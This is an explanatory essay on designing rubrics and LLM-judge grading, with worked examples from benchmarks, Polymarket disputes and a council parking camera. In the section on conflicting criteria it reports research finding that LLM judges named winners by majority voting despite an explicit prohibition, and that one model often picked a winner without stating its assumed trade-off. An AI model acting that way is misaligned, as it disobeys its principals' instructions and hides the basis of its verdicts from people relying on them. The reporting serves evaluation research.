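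Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, partly because the grading program rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes to this and other faults. The model also got a less restrictive set-up, so the grading faults may account for only part of the rise.

For the shop's word limit, the test replies should have 149, 150 and 151 words, and some should contain hyphens. For "considerate", managers should collect replies they hesitated over and each grade them independently, giving reasons, before seeing the LLM judge's verdicts. If the judge gives the same verdict every time on replies that divided the managers, it is applying a standard the shop never chose.

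Trying a rule on cases is a better way to test its clarity than reading it for unclear words. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) studied Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events. They gave four language models the rules for 549 bets whose outcome someone had disputed and 549 bets without a dispute. The best model told the two kinds apart 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

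Wen and colleagues conclude that clear wording isn't decisive in whether a dispute arises, but this is too strong, since the models may have been bad at spotting unclear wording. A vague rule also causes no trouble if events fall well inside or outside it. And many disputes have nothing to do with meaning. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the challenges they observed arose because someone had proposed an outcome too early.

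### A third verdict

Some borderline cases will remain after testing. A grader that can answer only "pass" or "fail" has to guess on these, so the developer can add the verdict "undetermined". A grader should use it only if it has all the relevant facts and can describe one reasonable reading on which the response passes and another on which it fails. Supervaluationists would recommend the same verdict when some admissible ways of making a word precise lead to a pass and others to a fail.

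Anthropic suggests letting an LLM judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't make any up. The developer should record "Unknown" separately from "undetermined", because someone has to search for a missing sales record but decide how to grade a doubtful reply.

Suppose the shop tests two systems on 100 complaints each. System A gets 78 passes, 14 fails and 8 undetermined verdicts. System B gets 81 passes, 17 fails and 2 undetermined verdicts. The shop could turn these into a single score in several ways:

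| Treatment of "undetermined" | System A | System B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a fail | 78 | 81 | B |
| Count it as a pass | 86 | 83 | A |
| Count it as half a pass | 82 | 82 | Neither |
| Leave those replies out | 84.8% | 82.7% | A |

None of these treatments follows from the instruction, so the shop should report each system's lowest and highest possible scores, which are 78 and 86 for A and 81 and 83 for B. These ranges overlap, so either system could rank higher depending on how the doubtful replies are graded. A third system with a range of 70 to 75 would rank below both regardless.

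One decision may be enough to settle the ranking. Suppose all ten doubtful replies point out that the customer should have known the shop's terms. A leads by 86 to 83 if the shop accepts such replies, and B leads by 81 to 78 if it rejects them. A manager could decide whether to accept them in a few minutes.

The range covers only uncertainty about the criterion. A different sample of 100 complaints could easily change either score by several points, so the shop has to account for sampling variation separately.

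A weighted rubric can also give a range. Priya's feedback scored 0.5 if its tone wasn't constructive and 0.83 if it was, so it should get "0.5 to 0.83" if the tone is undetermined. For a criterion with a negative weight, such as blaming a colleague, counting it as met gives the lowest score.

#### The objection that graders will overuse it

Graders may answer "undetermined" to save effort or avoid blame. If they did this for every reply, the range would be 0 to 100, which would be useless.

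The shop can detect graders who overuse "undetermined" by mixing in replies on which experts have already agreed. If one grader marks 15% of these clear replies "undetermined" and the others mark 2%, the problem is probably that grader rather than the criterion. It also helps to have graders write down both readings whenever they choose "undetermined", because that answer then takes more work than "pass" or "fail".

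Limiting the number of undetermined verdicts would be a mistake. If the shop allowed only five per 100 replies, a grader who met a sixth doubtful reply would have to guess. Some overuse of the verdict is also easier to tolerate than guessing, because the shop can see from a wide range that the score is uncertain.

### When clear criteria conflict

Graders can agree on every criterion and still be unable to decide which of two responses is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Response A compares walking, which is free, with the bus, which is faster for longer trips. Response B briefly recommends a single option.

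| Criterion | A | B | One set of weights | Another set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

All eight verdicts are clear, but the winner depends on the weights. A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the two criteria it passes weigh 0.35 each, and B wins by the same margin if they weigh 0.15 each. A rubric that allows both sets of weights doesn't determine a winner.

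Pan and colleagues turn this into a general rule. For each criterion k, let xₖ be 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if the verdicts are the same. With weights wₖ, A's lead is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

A grader should calculate A's smallest and largest lead over B across all the weights that the rubric allows. If both are positive, A wins, and if both are negative, B wins. In the travel example, the lead runs from −0.40 to 0.40, so the grader should name no winner. The paper uses the term "silent value completion" for naming one anyway without stating the trade-off behind the choice.

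#### How often judges invent a winner

To test this, Pan and colleagues built 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple tasks such as sums and unit conversions. The five criteria were correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. In 2,566 pairs, one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The answers were equal on all five criteria in 289 pairs, and the criteria conflicted in the other 1,345.

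The prompt included the correct result for each criterion, so the judges didn't have to grade the answers. The researchers told them to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting. If each answer was better on a different criterion, the correct verdict was "underdetermined", which the researchers kept separate from "equal".

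Six open models, running without a reasoning step, correctly judged every pair without a conflict, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the pairs with one. The researchers then swapped the labels A and B to see which choices stayed with the same answer. Across the models, 577 choices did, and all of them were for the answer that won on more criteria, although the researchers had banned majority voting in the prompt.

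Reasoning nearly removed the problem in a separate test of every possible combination of results. Three models with a reasoning step broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. They were also correct in all 3,402 judgments without a conflict, so they hadn't avoided mistakes by overusing the third verdict. But they had an exact rule for when to use that verdict, which a grader deciding whether something is "considerate" doesn't have.

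GPT-6.1-sol, a leading commercial model, had the harder task of grading the answers itself. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner in 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. When the prompt left the trade-off open, it named a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations, and in 119 of those (29.8% of the 400) it didn't state what it had assumed. The two prompts also required different output formats, which may have affected the comparison.

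#### Stating the trade-off

A developer who needs a winner can rank the criteria by priority, fix their weights or limit the weights to a range. Pan and colleagues tested a weight range on 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people judged chatbots on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. Requiring the winner to be no worse on any criterion decided 78.0% of the comparisons. Limiting each weight to between 0.20 and 0.40 raised this to 80.5%, because an answer that wins on three criteria and loses on one then leads by at least 0.60 to 0.40.

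Under another range, the safety criterion could weigh up to 0.55. An answer that lost only on safety could then trail 0.45 to 0.55, so it no longer won under the rule. The right range depends on how much the developer thinks safety matters.

With weights from 0.20 to 0.40, the additional decisions contradicted the person's own choice of winner in 3.9% of cases, compared with 0.9% for decisions that needed no trade-off.

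An exact rule for combining criteria also can't correct the verdicts that go into it. In MultiPref, another dataset, four people judged each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues applied the worse-on-nothing rule to 2,707 comparisons. The result contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6% of cases when they used that person's own verdicts on the criteria, and in 28.8% when they used the average verdicts of the other three people. A developer should therefore look at disagreements about the separate criteria before spending much time on their weights.

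### Precedents and adjudicators

People who settle a doubtful case can record the decision and apply it to similar cases later. Courts do this with precedents, and Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, adapted the method for online communities. For each new case:

1. A program finds the past cases whose text is most similar in meaning.
2. A person or a language model marks the ones that are similar enough to count as precedents.
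3. The decisions in those precedents determine the new verdict.

They tested the method on two tasks: deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and rating the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5 as two groups of people would. The 95 human participants used either written guidelines or 15 past cases, and language models did the same tasks.

Precedents significantly improved accuracy in four of the five groups. Accuracy rose by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and by 21 to 33 for language models. The exception was the Reddit community AmItheAsshole. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate doubtful comments, which leaves less for precedents to clear up.

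In the four groups where the method worked, the precedents had to be binding. Participants also gave their own final verdicts after seeing the past cases, and these were not significantly better than verdicts based on the guidelines. But in AmItheAsshole, past cases significantly helped people only when they were free to depart from them. With only one or three past cases, accuracy was unpredictable, and the number of cases at which it stopped improving differed between groups.

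"Accurate" here means matching what the community or group had decided, so following its earlier decisions works well even if some were unwise. A developer who adopts the method can expect more consistency but should review the old decisions separately.

Chen and Zhang's participants marked whether a past case applied but not why. It is better to record the reason too, along with the facts, the verdict and who decided. Heydari and Leowald's later proposal depends on such reasons to show which new cases an old decision covers.

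When no precedent applies, someone needs the authority to decide. The shop could name its head of customer service as *adjudicator*, the person who rules on doubtful replies. The adjudicator should usually be the writer of the instruction or someone responsible for its results, because the role requires deciding what the shop wants. If the same question keeps coming up, the adjudicator should reword the criterion.

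### Whether Zelensky wore a suit

An adjudicator can end a dispute without showing that the question had an answer. In 2025, Polymarket took bets on whether the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July* says that "Yes" would win if an authentic photograph or video from 22 May to 30 June showed him "wearing a suit". The rule didn't define a suit, and it named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source for the result.

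In late June, Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Bankless (2025) reports that dozens of media outlets called his outfit that week a suit. Even a community-run Polymarket account wrote that he wore one, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*.

Everyone could see the same pictures, so more facts about the clothes were unlikely to help. Opponents of "Yes" said the outfit lacked a tie and wasn't a matching set. They also had a precedent. The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over Zelenskyy suit bet* explains that UMA, the system that settles Polymarket's disputes, had ruled in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. Supporters of "Yes" replied that the outfit was a suit by most definitions. DL News quotes one who argued that the rule was about what the media believed, not what anyone else thought.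 So "suit" was vague, and the rule was ambiguous about whether the clothes or the media reports should decide the outcome.

UMA settles disputes by a vote among holders of its digital token, who get more votes the more tokens they have at stake. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that the final vote was 93.25% for "No", 5.44% for "Yes", 1.30% for "not yet" and 0.02% for "Unknown / 50-50". Polymarket settled the bet as "No" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading.

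This decided who got the money, but it didn't show that "suit" had excluded the outfit all along. The percentages count tokens, not people. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that UMA also takes tokens from voters on the losing side. Liu and colleagues point out that in such systems the winning vote defines the correct outcome. A voter who found the case doubtful therefore had a reason to vote as others probably would, and the May ruling made their votes easy to guess, so almost nobody had a reason to choose the third verdict, although it was available.

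Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone pay a deposit to send a vote to independent reviewers, who could penalise voters for an objectively wrong result. A bet from March 2025 asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. UMA accepted "Yes" although the two countries had reached no qualifying agreement, and reviewers could have corrected that from public evidence. Review would have helped less with the suit, because reviewers would have had the same pictures and the same undefined word as the voters.

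For the same reason, a language model can predict the vote without finding the right answer. Wen and colleagues had models with web search judge 259 settled disputes, and the best one matched UMA's result in 89.6% of them. Where the facts were clear, a match is good evidence that the model can find them. In a case like the suit, a match may show only that the model can predict how UMA's voters decide.

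A later Polymarket bet had a better rule. *Struct's Zelenskyy wears a suit and tie during next Trump meeting* records that the rule defined a suit and tie as a jacket, trousers, dress shirt and necktie, and included a picture of the formal military clothes Zelenskyy had worn before. The definition makes clear that a tie is required, but it also contains the words "as commonly understood", so people could still disagree about an unusual jacket.

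### A rubric for reporting parked vehicles

Suppose a council puts a camera beside its "No parking" sign and has an AI assistant write a report on each stop. The council wants the reports to be accurate and fair. Before writing the rubric, it decides that stops of under 30 seconds don't count as parking, stops of over 300 seconds do, and its parking supervisor will decide the rest. The rubric's weights add up to 10.

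| Criterion | Weight | Grader | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report gives a place, a start time, an end time and a registration number or "none" | 1 | Program | The form has a box for each |
| The times match the camera's log | 2 | Program | The log settles any dispute, and a program can compare the numbers |
| The report places the vehicle in the no-parking stretch if any wheel was over the line on the council's plan, and outside it otherwise | 1 | Program with position data | The plan and the rule about wheels leave nothing to interpret |
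| Everything in the report about the driver and passengers appears in the recording | 2 | LLM judge with the recording | The facts settle it, but the grader has to understand pictures |
| The report mentions any exemption that the recording shows: a breakdown, a traffic queue or an emergency vehicle at work | 1 | LLM judge with the recording | The council has listed the exemptions, so most cases are easy to recognise |
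| Unless an exemption applies, the report says "not parked" for under 30 seconds, "parked" for over 300 and "refer" for anything between | 1 | Program, using the judge's finding on exemptions | The council has chosen exact limits |
| The report also says "refer" for a kind of stop that the council has never considered | 1 | Supervisor | Nobody can list such stops in advance |
| The report is fair to the driver | 1 | LLM judge, then the supervisor if undetermined | "Selfish" clearly fails, but people may disagree about "ignored the sign" |

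To apply the criterion on unforeseen stops, the supervisor reads every referred report and a random sample of the others. Without the sample, she would miss any report in which the assistant had mistaken a delivery robot for an ordinary parked van.

The council also has to say what happens when criteria conflict. A driver may have to pay a fine because of a report, so a report with a wrong time or an invented detail scores 0, even if it meets every other criterion.

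In the case of the driver who stops for 90 seconds while a passenger collects a prescription, the assistant gets all the facts right and writes "refer", but adds that the driver "ignored the sign". The LLM judge marks fairness "undetermined", so the report scores 9 to 10 out of 10. The supervisor then decides that "ignored" is unfair because the recording doesn't show whether the driver saw the sign, and the score becomes 9.

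She also has to decide whether the driver parked. Suppose she says no, because the driver stayed at the wheel and could have moved at once. She records the facts and her reason under her name. If another driver waits at the wheel for 100 seconds the next day, she can follow the precedent. If that driver goes into the shop instead, her reason doesn't apply, and she has to decide again.

Before the council uses the rubric, two wardens should separately grade reports on stops of 29, 31, 299 and 301 seconds, a car with one wheel over the line, and an ambulance whose crew are eating lunch. They will probably agree on all but the ambulance, because a crew on a lunch break may not count as "at work". The supervisor can decide whether it does and add a sentence to the list of exemptions.
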